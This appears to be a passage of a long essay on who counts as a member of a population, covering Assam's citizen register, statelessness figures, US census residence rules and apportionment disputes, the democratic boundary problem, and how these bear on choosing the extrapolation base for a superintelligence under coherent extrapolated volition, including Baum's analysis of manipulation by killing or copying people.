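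The main cause was a new reading of one vague exception to the rule. People in Group B also had to prove where they were born without birth certificates. Critics see the ruling as deliberate exclusion, and they have a strong case because it went back 84 years and most of those affected were of Haitian descent.

### The Assam register

Assam, in north-eastern India, borders Bangladesh, and migration has dominated its politics for decades. Under a 1985 agreement, people who arrived after 24 March 1971, just before Bangladesh's war of independence, are foreigners. The National Register of Citizens was an attempt to apply that date to the whole population. Applicants had to produce a document showing that they or an ancestor had been in Assam by then. If they relied on an ancestor, they needed another document to prove the relationship.

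About 33 million people applied. The final register, published on 31 August 2019, left out about 1.9 million of them.

This was fairly clear for a membership rule, but it required poor families in a state that floods every year to produce papers almost fifty years old. Married women often had no papers connecting them to their fathers, and clerks had spelled the same name differently on different rolls. If people could not prove that their families had been there in 1971, the register treated them as though their families had not been.

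The main cause was therefore the burden of proof. An example with invented numbers shows how much harm it can do even when the clerks are careful. Suppose a million people apply and 98% of them are genuine members. One genuine member in twenty has lost the necessary papers, and one outsider in ten has forged some.

| | Members excluded | Outsiders excluded | Outsiders admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
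| Applicants must prove membership | 49,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Officials must disprove it, and manage to for half the outsiders | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When applicants have to prove membership, nearly three-quarters of the people excluded are genuine members. This happens because members greatly outnumber outsiders, so a small rate of missing papers among them produces more exclusions than a very high rate among outsiders. Putting the burden on officials would admit 8,000 more outsiders and save 49,000 members. (The zero is optimistic, since officials sometimes "disprove" things that are true.)

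Deliberate exclusion explains less in Assam than in Myanmar. The register left out many Hindus as well as Muslims, which disappointed some of the politicians who had wanted it. That December, however, India's parliament opened a path to citizenship for non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries. This path could give citizenship to some of the Hindus left off the register, but not to the Muslims.

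Being left off the register did not by itself make anyone a foreigner. Those excluded could appeal to special tribunals, where they again had to prove their citizenship, but five years later officials had still not issued the rejection slips they needed to appeal.

### How many people are stateless

UNHCR counted about 4.5 million stateless people at the end of 2025, 3% more than a year earlier. Its *Global Report 2025* (2026) gives the total as 4,477,320, but the evidence does not support that much precision. The figure includes people of "undetermined nationality", who lack proof of any nationality and either have links to several countries or live in a country whose authorities think they may belong elsewhere.

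The agency says the true number is probably much higher. Only 100 countries supplied data, and some countries with known stateless populations supplied none. The Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *Global Overview* adds that some governments report only part of the stateless population they know about.

The global statelessness figure can't include all 1.9 million people left off the register in Assam, India, although many of them seem to fit the description of undetermined nationality. Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire, Thailand and Myanmar account for about 3.3 million of the total, which leaves about 1.2 million for all other countries.

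The count includes only stateless people who have been identified, so it can also rise when registration improves. UNHCR attributes recent increases in Bangladesh and Malaysia mainly to better registration, including of people who had arrived in earlier years.

In 2025, 46,100 people acquired a nationality or had one confirmed, mostly in Thailand and South Sudan. At that rate, it would take almost a century to help everyone now counted as stateless, even if no more children were born stateless.

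### What a default can do

The words "would otherwise be stateless" cover Lena's case and others like it, including ones nobody has thought of, because they refer to the result of the other rules. A definition of A's citizens that refers only to A cannot do this. A could instead add a clause for the children of people from B, but it would need another for the next country with a birthplace rule, and a new one whenever a foreign parliament changed its law.

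A more careful definition of parentage doesn't help a foundling, because we still don't know who her parents were. Somebody has to decide what to do when there isn't enough evidence, and if the legislature doesn't write a default rule, the clerk has to apply one. In Assam, people without papers stayed off the register, which was also a default rule, but one that favoured exclusion.

The usual objection to generous defaults is that they reward missing documents. If a child without papers becomes a citizen, parents have a reason to hide or destroy her papers, or not to register her with their own consulate. Honest families who keep their documents may get nothing. Governments that worry about illegal immigration also fear that parents will use the child's new nationality to stay in the country.

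Parents could try to exploit the default rules in the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness by hiding their child's nationality. The foundling rule is particularly open to this because it depends on nobody knowing the facts. Article 1 is harder to exploit because it covers only children who have no nationality, and hiding a passport does not remove a nationality. The foundling presumption can be defeated by proof to the contrary, and the Convention lets a state cancel a nationality obtained by fraud even if that leaves the person stateless. Parents would also risk years of hardship for their child. UNHCR notes that stateless people may be unable to go to school, see a doctor, work legally or open a bank account.

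Finland applies the article 1 safeguard whatever the parents' residence status, because the child did not choose the parents' conduct. Its representative gave this reason at an event described in the Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *65th Anniversary of the 1961 Convention Global Event Highlights* (2026).

Strict document rules also create bad incentives, because people who can buy a good forgery pass while people who lost their papers in a flood fail. A sensible default would account for how common missing papers are among genuine members. A missing birth certificate is suspicious in a country that registers every birth, but it is only weak evidence against a claim where half of births go unregistered.

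Somebody still has to apply a default rule. Sihle Nxumalo, a formerly stateless South African, said at the same event that the safeguards exist on paper but officials resist using them. He asked for 19 years before they did what the law already required. A machine might apply such a rule on the first day, but it would apply a clause like Myanmar's just as quickly.

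## Census counting rules

A census has to determine a whole population as of a single date, which makes it the legal exercise closest to drawing up an extrapolation base. Census officials normally count everyone living in the country on that date, including stateless people and other noncitizens. In the United States, the date is Census Day, 1 April of every year ending in zero. The main purpose of the American count is to apportion the 435 seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population.

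### Where people are and where they live

Officials can count people where they happen to be or where they usually live. Ireland counts everyone where they spend census night, so its count includes a tourist staying in a Dublin hotel but not a Dubliner on holiday in Spain. This rule takes very little judgment to apply, and it produces few duplicates because each person spends the night in only one place. But it makes the total for a seaside town depend on the season in which the census is held.

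The United States counts people at their "usual residence", which the Census Bureau has long defined as the place where a person lives and sleeps most of the time. The idea comes from the law for the first census, in 1790, which referred to a person's "usual place of abode". Counting people this way gives a better picture of who uses a town's schools and roads, but officials need further rules for people with several homes or none.

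The distinction would matter much less for an extrapolation base that covered the whole world, because people away from home are still on Earth. The definition would have to specify who is a member, but not where to count them. A clause about "everyone on Earth at noon" would still leave out a few astronauts.

### The 2020 criteria

The Census Bureau published its criteria for the 2020 census in the Federal Register (2018), with instructions for 21 kinds of living situation. The Bureau counts most people at their usual residence, people in certain institutions at the institution, and people with no usual residence wherever they are on Census Day.

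| Person | Included in 2020? | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Baby born on Census Day | Yes | The home where the baby will mostly live, even if still in hospital |
| Baby born the next day | No | |
| Person who died the day before Census Day | No | |
| Person who died on Census Day | Yes | Their usual home |
| College student living away from home | Yes | Their college address |
| Boarding school pupil | Yes | The parents' home |
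| Prisoner | Yes | The prison |
| Person staying in a homeless shelter | Yes | The shelter |
| Soldier deployed abroad from an American base | Yes | Their usual home in the United States |
| Soldier stationed abroad | For apportionment only | Their home state |
| American working in Paris for a private company | No | |
| Foreign student at an American college | Yes | Their college address |
| Foreign tourist | No | |

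The rules on birth and death treat Census Day as a whole day. The Census Bureau's *2010 Census Residence Rule and Residence Situations* puts the cutoff for births at 11:59:59 p.m. A man who dies at 1 a.m. on Census Day and a girl born at 11 p.m. that day both count, although they were never alive at the same time. This makes no practical difference to a headcount, but an AI that had to read everyone's mind as it stood at one time would need an exact moment and time zone.

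The Census Bureau usually counts people where they live and sleep most of the time. Boarding school pupils may sleep at school for most of the year, but the Bureau counts them at their parents' home because they are young, depend on their parents and are likely to return home. One member of the public objected that college students are often just as dependent. The Bureau reasonably kept the distinction, but the exception shows that where people live and sleep was never its only consideration.

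Of the 77,995 comments on the draft criteria, 77,863 asked the Bureau to count prisoners at their home addresses. Most prisoners can't vote, but counting them at the prison increases the population of the surrounding district, and with it the influence of the neighbours who do vote. Critics added that many prisoners come from Black and Latino city neighbourhoods, while prisons are often in white rural areas. Jarosz reports that 48% of the 2.2 million people in adult correctional facilities in 2017 had lived at a different residence a year earlier.

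Only four comments supported counting prisoners at the prison. The Bureau kept the rule anyway, reasoning that prisoners live and sleep there, and offered to help states that wanted to count them at their old addresses when drawing districts. It was right not to treat the comments as a vote, because commenters are not a representative sample of the public, but whether the complaint about voting power is valid doesn't depend on how many people made it.

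For homeless people, the Bureau falls back on the Irish method. It counts people at shelters and at the outdoor sites where they stay, and at soup kitchens if they have no usual home elsewhere. This is a good default rule because it requires no papers and can be applied to anyone a census worker can find, though it still misses people nobody finds.

Foreign diplomats who live in the United States count too, although their children born there do not become citizens.

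### The whole number of persons

The original Constitution apportioned House seats by the number of free people, excluding "Indians not taxed", plus three-fifths of "all other Persons", meaning enslaved people. Southern delegates wanted to count enslaved people in full because that would have given slaveholding states more seats, while many northern delegates wanted to leave them out. The fraction was an insult, but a full count would not have helped enslaved people, because other people chose the representatives under any of these formulas.

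The Fourteenth Amendment replaced the fraction in 1868 with "the whole number of persons in each State", still excluding "Indians not taxed". Southern states could now gain seats by counting freed people in full while preventing them from voting. The amendment therefore also reduces a state's representation if it denies the vote to adult male citizens, but Congress never enforced that penalty.

"Indians not taxed" referred broadly to Native Americans who lived under tribal government. Kermis, a former branch chief at the Bureau, and Shawber date the end of their exclusion to 1940 in *Why the 2030 Census May Not Live Up to the Previous Decennial* (2026). The phrase is still in the Constitution, but officials now treat it as applying to no one.

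In *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), two Texas voters challenged the state's use of senate districts with roughly equal total populations. Their districts had unusually many eligible voters, so their votes had less influence than votes in districts with more children and noncitizens. They wanted Texas to equalise the number of eligible voters instead. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Texas could use total population. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that representatives serve everyone who lives in their district, and that people who can't vote still have an interest in matters such as schools. The Court left open whether a state could choose to count only eligible voters.

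A census therefore gives weight to a place, and the voters there decide how to use it. CEV is supposed to give weight to each member's own wishes, which would avoid the prison problem because people living near a prison would not gain the prisoners' influence. A similar problem would arise if the AI let parents' wishes stand in for those of their infants. Parents in large families would then have extra weight, much as voters do in a district with many children.

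### Overseas staff and a seat for Washington

Small changes to the counting rules can decide who governs. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a proposal for the 2030 count, explains that before 1970 officials assigned federal staff overseas to a state only once, in 1900. During the Vietnam War the Bureau counted service members abroad toward the states they had declared as home when they joined. In 1990 it did the same for all the Defense Department's overseas employees.

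The 1990 decision added about 920,000 people to the states' totals and moved a House seat from Massachusetts to Washington. Massachusetts sued, arguing that people on a base in Germany were not "in" any state and that the military's records of their homes were unreliable. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld the count. It said usual residence "can mean more than mere physical presence" and may include some allegiance or lasting tie to a place. The Court thought the Constitution allowed the government's choice but did not require it.

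Utah tried to extend that reasoning after the 2000 census, when it missed the last House seat by fewer than 900 people. About 11,000 of its residents were abroad as Mormon missionaries and would normally come home after two years. Utah argued that if soldiers overseas counted, missionaries should too, but the courts rejected the claim. A missionary's tie to Utah may well be stronger than a career soldier's tie to the state where he enlisted, but the government has payroll records for its own staff and no such list of everyone else abroad.

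### People nobody had observed

Utah's second challenge was to imputation, which means filling gaps in the data with estimates. If census workers visit a house several times, nobody answers, and the neighbours can't help, the Bureau copies the result from a similar address nearby. If three people live at that address, it records three people at the house where nobody answered. The Bureau can also use imputation to decide whether a house is occupied or whether an address is a home.

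Imputation added about 1.2 million people to the 2000 count, roughly 0.4% of the total. It increased North Carolina's population by a larger proportion than Utah's, which was enough to give North Carolina the seat.

In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), Utah argued that federal law banned statistical sampling for apportionment and that the Constitution required an "actual Enumeration". The sampling ban had already blocked a plan to adjust the 2000 count, according to The Census Project's *Rule Change on Releasing Decennial Census Population Information* (2026). Five justices upheld imputation, which fills a few gaps after officials have tried to reach everyone. They distinguished it from sampling, in which officials deliberately study part of the population to estimate the whole. Leaving the gaps blank would also be a guess, usually a less accurate one, because it assumes nobody lived there.

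Justice Clarence Thomas replied that an enumeration means counting individuals, and that the framers wanted to keep estimates out because politicians could manipulate them. That danger is real, since whoever chooses the method may be able to predict which party it will help. But 0.4% is a small correction, and the Bureau chose its method before anyone knew that Utah and North Carolina would be so close.

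Imputing a person to an extrapolation base would be much more ambitious than imputing one to a census, because the AI needs people's wishes as well as their number. If it couldn't read someone's mind, it could assign him the average wishes of people like him. This would mostly add to those people's influence, but it might still be better than assigning him no wishes. The designer would have to decide in advance whether to do this, because leaving him out would also affect the result.

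### Checking the count

After the 2020 census, the Bureau ran a Post-Enumeration Survey, a second, independent count in a sample of areas. The Bureau then matched the two sets of records to find people the census had missed, counted more than once or wrongly included.

The estimate uses the same reasoning as biologists who mark fish, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. Let *C* be the number of people the census recorded correctly, *P* the number the survey found, and *M* the number who appear in both. The estimated population is

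*N* = *C* × *P* / *M*

Suppose the census correctly recorded 900 people in an area, the survey found 500, and 450 of those 500 were also in the census. The census counted 90% of the people in the survey, so the Bureau assumes the census counted 90% of everyone and estimates a population of 1,000. This works only if people missed by the census are no more likely than others to be missed by the survey, but someone who avoids officials will probably avoid both.

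The survey found a national undercount of only 0.24%, too small to distinguish from zero. The errors for particular groups were larger:

| Group | Estimated net error in 2020 |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 5.64% undercount |
| Hispanic people | 4.99% undercount |
| Black people | 3.30% undercount |
| Children under five | 2.79% undercount |
| Non-Hispanic white people | 1.64% overcount |
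| Asian people | 2.62% overcount |

The census can count people twice when a family lists a student who is also on a college's roll, or when someone fills in forms for two homes. The census missed about 18.8 million people, but duplicates, other mistaken entries and imputed people almost exactly offset these omissions in the national total. A total can therefore be nearly correct even when the list of members behind it contains millions of mistakes.

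Young children are easy to miss because adults fill in the form. A child who splits the week between two parents may appear on neither form, and a grandmother may not think of a baby staying with her as part of her household. The Bureau also estimates the number of children from birth records, deaths and migration. By this estimate, the census undercounts children under five by about 5.4%, nearly twice the survey's figure. This estimate is probably more accurate than the survey's, because a grandmother who leaves a baby off the census form may also fail to mention the baby to an interviewer.

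The survey excluded prisons, dormitories, shelters and other group accommodation, so it gives no error rate for many of the people who are hardest to place under the residence criteria. Someone checking an AI's list of humanity against a second list would also need to know whom the second list was likely to miss.

### The Sentinelese

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel Island, an Indian island in the Bay of Bengal. They have repeatedly driven off visitors, and Indian law forbids people to approach the island, partly because outsiders could bring diseases to which the islanders have no immunity. Census officials therefore watched from a distance, recording 39 people in 2001 and 15 in 2011.

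The count more likely fell because fewer people were in view than because the population shrank. Both figures are minimums, since officials could not see anyone who stayed in the forest. Outside estimates range from a few dozen to several hundred. India could not impute the rest because there are no comparable villages to copy figures from.

Arbital would include uncontacted tribes in the extrapolation base, and a clause covering all living human beings would include them without a count. A clause that relied on India's census would allot 15 places to the Sentinelese without naming the people who fill them. The AI would also have to find out what the Sentinelese want without harming them, and their treatment of visitors suggests that they want strangers to stay away.

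### Undocumented immigrants

No American census has left residents out of the count because of their immigration status. In July 2020 President Trump ordered officials to try to subtract people who were in the country illegally from the totals used for apportionment. His memorandum relied partly on *Franklin*, where the Supreme Court had recognised that the president has some discretion over the final figures. New York and other states sued. In *Trump v. New York* (2020), the Court dismissed their case as premature by six votes to three, because nobody yet knew how many people the government could identify or whether any state would gain or lose a seat. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have ruled the policy unlawful. The Bureau did not finish the figures before Trump left office, and President Biden revoked the memorandum on his first day.

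Attorneys general from four Republican states then sued in Louisiana to exclude people without legal status, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026). Missouri's attorney general filed another suit, which also asked for new figures for 2020. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the census, acknowledged to senators in early 2026 that citizenship was not a factor in apportionment under the Constitution, according to The Independent's *Immigrant rights groups seek to dismiss a Republican lawsuit to exclude noncitizens*.

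That September, Lutnick signed a proposal to exclude every noncitizen who is not a lawful permanent resident (green card holder). This goes well beyond the 2020 memorandum because it would leave out foreign students and temporary workers who are in the country legally. It would also exclude refugees and people who have been granted asylum, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Officially Moves to Reshape National Political Power With New Changes*. Missouri then dropped its case, "to no one's surprise", according to Schneider (2026) in *Missouri drops lawsuit after Trump administration unveils proposal to cut unauthorized immigrants*.

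The proposal argues that the people it excludes are not "true inhabitants" because they lack "a sufficient tie and allegiance to the United States" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It relies on *Franklin* for the idea that residence can include allegiance. *Sanctuary States Should NOT Be Rewarded*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, illustrates this idea with an Army sergeant in Germany who counts towards Ohio and a German tourist in Columbus who does not. Supporters also object that a state that gains a House seat through illegal immigration takes it from another state, because the number of seats is fixed.

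The example shows that "persons in each State" can't mean everyone who is physically present. But the old definition already excludes the tourist, who doesn't live in Columbus, while a family that has lived in Houston without legal status for fifteen years clearly lives there. *Franklin* allowed officials to use lasting ties to a state to count people who were away from it, which gives little support for excluding people who live there.

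Opponents of exclusion, such as the ACLU (2026), rely mainly on the constitutional text and on practice since 1790. The amendment says "persons", and its drafters named the one group they wanted to leave out. In the 1860s, Congress considered basing apportionment on voters but decided against it, knowing that many northern states had large immigrant populations. In *Trump v. Barbara*, Chief Justice Roberts relied on Coke's view that even a temporary visitor owes allegiance in return for protection. That case was about citizenship, so it doesn't settle the meaning of residence, but it makes lack of allegiance a weak reason for exclusion.

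The complaint about seats is a fair point about political power, though it applies to any resident who can't vote. States with many children, for example, also gain seats. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Co-Leads Multistate Fight* (2026) estimates that the rule would exclude 16.1 million people, as many as live in about 21 House districts. Far fewer than 21 seats would move, because every state would lose some population. Pew estimated in 2020 that excluding only unauthorised immigrants would take one seat each from California, Florida and Texas and give one each to Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio, according to Latina Lista's *From 1790 to 2030, the Census Counted Everyone* (2026).

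The proposal would also change how officials decide where citizens live. A person's usual residence would be the place where they "lawfully" spent the most days between 3 January and 1 April, with tax records as evidence. According to Latina Lista, an hour in a place would count as a day there. A retired couple from Michigan who spend every winter in Florida would probably be counted as Floridians for the next ten years, although they live in Michigan most of the year.

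The New Republic's *Trump Census Rule Change Could Leave Millions of Americans Uncounted* reports an advocacy coalition's warning that the tax test could miss 20% of the population. The coalition gets this figure by adding 38 million people who don't file tax returns to as many as 30 million whose census and tax addresses don't match. This looks like an upper limit, because the coalition assumes the Bureau would drop everyone whose records are missing or inconsistent, and people who don't file a return may still have other tax records, such as an employer's wage statement.

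The Bureau would also have to find out who has a green card. *The 2030 Census is in Trouble*, a census historian's article in *Can We Still Govern?*, notes that when officials send out the forms they don't know whether an address is occupied, let alone the residents' legal status. They could match answers to other government records or add a question about status, and the proposal invites comments on adding one. Either could frighten people who are entitled to be counted, including citizens who live with noncitizens. The Hispanic undercount rose from 1.54% in 2010 to 4.99% in 2020, after a public fight over a citizenship question that was never added to the form. The pandemic also disrupted the 2020 census, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from fear.

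The Bureau had received 149,928 comments when the comment period closed on 2 November 2026, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the rule. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that most opposed the rule, while 45 House Republicans wrote in support. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November. The Bureau must send Congress the census topics by April 2027 and the exact questions by April 2028. The next president takes office in January 2029, more than a year before Census Day, and could change the definition of a resident again.

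## Whether a population can decide its own membership

A democracy can't settle who may vote by voting alone, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. Suppose a town of 5,000 people is deciding whether to let the 3,000 people in a neighbouring suburb vote in its elections, and 40% of the town and 90% of the suburb are in favour. If only the town votes, the proposal fails by 3,000 to 2,000. If the suburb votes too, it passes by 4,700 to 3,300. The town could hold an earlier vote on who should take part, but someone would have to choose the voters for that one as well.

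Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan set it out in 1983 and concluded that democratic procedures can't solve it, because each procedure presupposes a group of people entitled to use it.

### Everyone affected or everyone governed

If voting can't settle who the voters are, we might instead use a principle, such as giving a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. This principle explains why it seems wrong for a country to dump waste in a river without asking the people downstream. Gustaf Arrhenius (2005) and Robert Goodin (2007) defend versions of it.

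But we often can't tell who is affected until we know the decision. If a council can build either a dam or a library, the farmers whose land the dam would flood are affected only if the dam wins. Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible option might affect. He accepts that this would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

The main rival principle would give a say to everyone who has to obey the resulting rules. This is closer to how countries work, and it resembles Chief Justice Roberts's reading of "jurisdiction" as the power to govern. But it would give a vote to a tourist visiting for a week and exclude people downstream who drink the polluted water but live under different laws from the polluter.

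These objections are much weaker when the decision-maker is a superintelligence. Its choices could affect and bind every person on Earth, so both principles would include all living humans. The principles differ over animals. A decision can affect a hen as badly as a person, but she can't obey a rule, so only the first principle clearly includes her.

### Baum's argument

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to machines. His target is any scheme that takes an AI's values from the combined views of a group, including CEV. The argument has roughly five steps:

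1. A group has no single combined view for a machine to discover. The result depends on whose views go in (standing), how someone finds out what those views are (measurement) and how they are put together (aggregation).
2. Different choices about standing can lead to very different behaviour.
3. A group can debate who should belong to it, but its answer depends on who takes part in the debate and how they reach a decision.
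4. The first members therefore have to come from outside the process.
5. The designers set up the process, so they have to choose the first members and can't leave the choice to the AI.

Baum illustrates the second step with self-driving cars. Driving fast suits the passengers, while driving efficiently suits almost everyone else. If a car learned its habits only from passengers, only they would have standing. He cites a study in which programming choices changed such cars' energy efficiency by 13%, which would add up across a worldwide fleet.

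He uses women's suffrage as his example for the third and fourth steps. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. The electorate enlarged itself, but if the men had refused, the women's objections would not have counted in that vote.

The third and fourth steps are hard to fault. The fifth is slightly too strong, because a legislature or an international conference could choose the first members and tell the engineers to include them. But the same problem would remain, because someone has to decide who sits in the legislature or attends the conference.

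The argument undermines the hope that designers can avoid moral choices by deferring to society. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree with Seth Baum on this in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that combining people's preferences moves the moral questions to a less visible place, such as the inside of a trained model. But the argument doesn't show that designers should write their own morality into the machine instead. Seth Baum points out that a programmer who did so would be giving standing to herself alone.

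A supporter of CEV can accept that someone must choose the first members and still question the second step. If every reasonable starting group would reach the same final membership after enough reflection, it wouldn't matter much which group the designers picked.

Baum gives a reason to doubt this. Humans might well prefer to stay human, and he cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of human enhancement technologies. If only humans have standing, enhanced "posthumans" may never exist, but if posthumans have standing too, their wish to exist would count against the humans' wish to stay as they are. Each starting group could protect its own kind, and further reflection would not obviously lead the two to agree.

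### Can a modest base enlarge itself?

Yudkowsky's answer is to start with living humans, whose extrapolated wishes can admit others later.

How far such a base grows can depend on who is in it at the start. Suppose it starts with 100 Greens, who would admit the Blues but not the Reds, while the Blues would admit everybody. If there are 120 Blues, they outvote the Greens once admitted, and the Reds get in too. If there are only 80 Blues, the Greens keep their majority and the Reds stay out, even though the Greens admitted the Blues. If the base had started with the Blues instead, everyone would have got in whatever the numbers.

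Arbital also argues that living humans are an obvious group for people to agree on as long as nobody knows what the AI will conclude. If Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and not Bob's, she has to persuade Carol that her wishes are closer to Carol's than Bob's are. But Carol would do better to insist on having her own wishes included, and so would everyone else. The article compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments should settle the question.

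The comparison works better for questions about what the AI should do than for questions about whom it should consult. The scientists don't know which of them the experiment will favour, but a billionaire has a fair idea of how equal weighting will affect her influence, and a vegan knows roughly how hens would feel about farming.

A commenter on the article who disputes that this boundary is obvious makes a similar point. If you became dictator of the world tomorrow and didn't want to be a jerk, you could divide everything equally or leave everything as it was, and people would have fair complaints about either. Enormous wealth might satisfy people who just want a comfortable life, but many people also care about what the rest of the world is like, and those wishes would conflict however rich everyone became.

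The commenter suggests that a proposal meant to prevent conflict should give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight it. This would reward people for the trouble they could cause, which seems a bad way to share out the future. But it follows from Arbital's own political argument, which leaves out mammals partly because they can't withdraw their support.

Moret rejects that argument and uses the principle that everyone affected should have a say. A superintelligence could affect every sentient being, so all of them have a democratic claim to be included, even if most human voters would refuse it. On this view, a human vote against including animals carries no more authority than the town's vote against the suburb. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

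Moret also asks what would have happened if people had chosen the extrapolation base generations ago, when leaving out many powerless humans would not have seemed unfair to those in charge. We would want them to have considered the moral reasons, not what seemed acceptable at the time. Extrapolating only one person would be even simpler, but nobody thinks that simplicity makes it better.

Moret also objects that if including animals would change what the AI does, then leaving them out must mean that it takes less account of their interests. This is less convincing, because Arbital's worry is about animals' wishes, which are not the same as their interests. Humans could decide to end factory farming without wanting the planet's future to depend on what a squirrel would want if it were vastly more intelligent. The question is whether they would decide to end it, and Moret is right that their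 record gives little assurance.

Still, Moret doesn't claim that designers should definitely try the wider base. People who want a human base might react so strongly that animals end up worse off. An AI that valued digital minds might also create huge numbers of them and then fail to notice their suffering.

### When insiders opened the door

The history of voting rights gives some evidence about how often existing members admit new ones. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. In 1971 about two-thirds of them voted in favour. The men of one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, kept refusing women a vote in cantonal affairs until 1990, when Switzerland's highest court overruled them.

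White South Africans denied the black majority a vote in national elections for decades. In a 1992 referendum, after years of strikes, uprisings and foreign sanctions, more than two-thirds of white voters backed the negotiations that led to elections open to all adults two years later.

Members have also voted to exclude people, as the Cherokee did with the Freedmen in 2007, and successive governments of Myanmar have denied the Rohingya citizenship.

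Excluded groups that gained membership usually had some source of influence besides a good argument. Swiss women were the wives, mothers and daughters of the voters. Black South Africans could stop the mines and factories by refusing to work. The Freedmen had a treaty and a court that would enforce it. Groups outside an extrapolation base would have little such influence once the AI was running, because a strike would not work against a superintelligence.

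Those outside the base would have to rely on the insiders changing their minds. The Swiss reversal on women's suffrage shows that an electorate can change a great deal in twelve years, but some of that change came from younger men replacing older ones, and a base fixed on one date would gain no younger members. CEV would have to achieve the same effect by extrapolating the original members. That might work better than waiting for one generation to replace another, since the extrapolated voters would know more and have heard every argument, but nobody can check this in advance.

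All of these cases also involve human beings, whom a base of all living humans would already include. The remaining candidates are animals, digital minds, the dead and people not yet born. The CEV reply is most needed for these candidates, but the history is least useful there because no electorate has ever admitted any of them.

### Redefining members or killing rivals

People who know how an AI will choose its values have a reason to interfere with the choice. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, divides the ways they could interfere into changing the system's rules and changing the world to which the rules apply.

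| | Changing the design | Changing the world |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None, because Baum treats any change here as a change of design |

A designer could cheat by working out which of several defensible rules about standing produces the result she wants, then giving the respectable argument for that rule. Baum notes that American parties' positions on statehood for Washington, D.C. match their electoral interests. Outsiders could also hack the system or trick the designers into changing it.

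Killing can change a population's membership because most rules don't count the dead. Baum imagines two countries, one investing in AI and the other in weapons. The first builds a superintelligence and tells it to follow the values of everyone currently alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors. The rule, though generous, gives the country that lost the AI race a reason to commit genocide, and a country that miscalculated could start a nuclear war that ruined both sides.

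This may seem far-fetched for a less powerful AI, and Baum agrees that states would be unlikely to kill on such a scale for small stakes. But past killings already affect who is alive to be consulted. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, far more people today would hold values common in those societies, including more concern for nonhumans and future generations. An AI that consults only the living would be consulting a population shaped by conquest.

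Governments can also change the population by influencing births. Some have encouraged certain groups to have more children, and others have sterilised people from groups they wanted to shrink.

Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts the result in the actor's favour, which includes good actions such as campaigning for women's suffrage and teaching ethics. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. They can't get it by asking the population, because manipulation changes who is in the population and what they think. Even murder passes a test that checks only whether the right people have standing, because a rule that includes all living adults still includes all living adults after a massacre. To object, a designer has to appeal to the law or to a moral theory that doesn't depend on who is counted.

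### A trillion copies

Changing a population by copying people could be much easier than changing it by killing them. The LessWrong post *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* tells a story in which Dr. Evil learns in 2045 that his rivals will start CEV in a week. He can't build a competing AI in time, so he scans his brain and stores a trillion copies of it. He gives each copy a slightly different experience in case the machine counts identical copies as one person, but keeps them similar enough to compress into the storage he has.

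If *N* people are alive and one of them makes *c* copies of himself, and every mind has equal weight, his share of the base is

(*c* + 1) / (*N* + *c*)

For a world of 8 billion people, this gives:

| Copies | Copier's share | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 8 billion | Almost 100% |
| 81 million | 1% | 99% |
| 889 million | 10% | 90% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 80% | 20% |
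| 1 trillion | 99.2% | 0.8% |

Dr. Evil may not need his copies to form a majority. Under CEV, the strength and clarity of people's wishes also count, and his copies would all clearly want the same thing. Under some methods of combining wishes, 1% could be enough. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this problem in a bargaining scheme of Bostrom's, in which a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be a hundred times as bad as a good future would be good. The others might surrender almost everything to avoid a 1% chance of it.

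A rival could respond by making a trillion copies of herself. She and Dr. Evil would then each have just under half of the total, and the other 8 billion people would share 0.4%. If the two kept making copies, the one with more storage would end up with the larger share.

A bloc can increase its share of the weight by copying its members, much as it can by killing outsiders. A bloc of one billion people in a world of 8 billion has an eighth of the weight. It could reach half by adding 6 billion copies or by killing 6 billion outsiders.

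The obvious fix is to give copies no weight, but Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude AIs merely because they would outvote us, and compares this to white South Africans disenfranchising the black majority. The comparison has some force for AI systems with lives and aims of their own. It has much less for Dr. Evil's archive because, unlike the black majority, the archive was created to win a vote.

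Another option is to ignore population changes that somebody caused in order to influence the result. One comment under the post describes a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into a trillion branches to test a trillion hypotheses, planning to merge them when he finds the answer. If the machine starts while the branches are separate, he dominates the base by accident, and this rule would not exclude them. Intention also looks arbitrary as a test of past changes. Another commenter asks why copying should be disqualified if nobody proposes to add back the descendants the Carthaginians would have had if Rome had not destroyed their city.

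The commenter who described the scientist would avoid counting by extrapolating every human who could possibly exist. That would make copying pointless, but the designers would have to say which possible minds are human. If they judged by resemblance to a typical human mind, whoever picked the typical mind would largely decide the outcome. If they used the average of existing minds as the typical mind, Dr. Evil's copies would shift that average.

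### What an early reference date does

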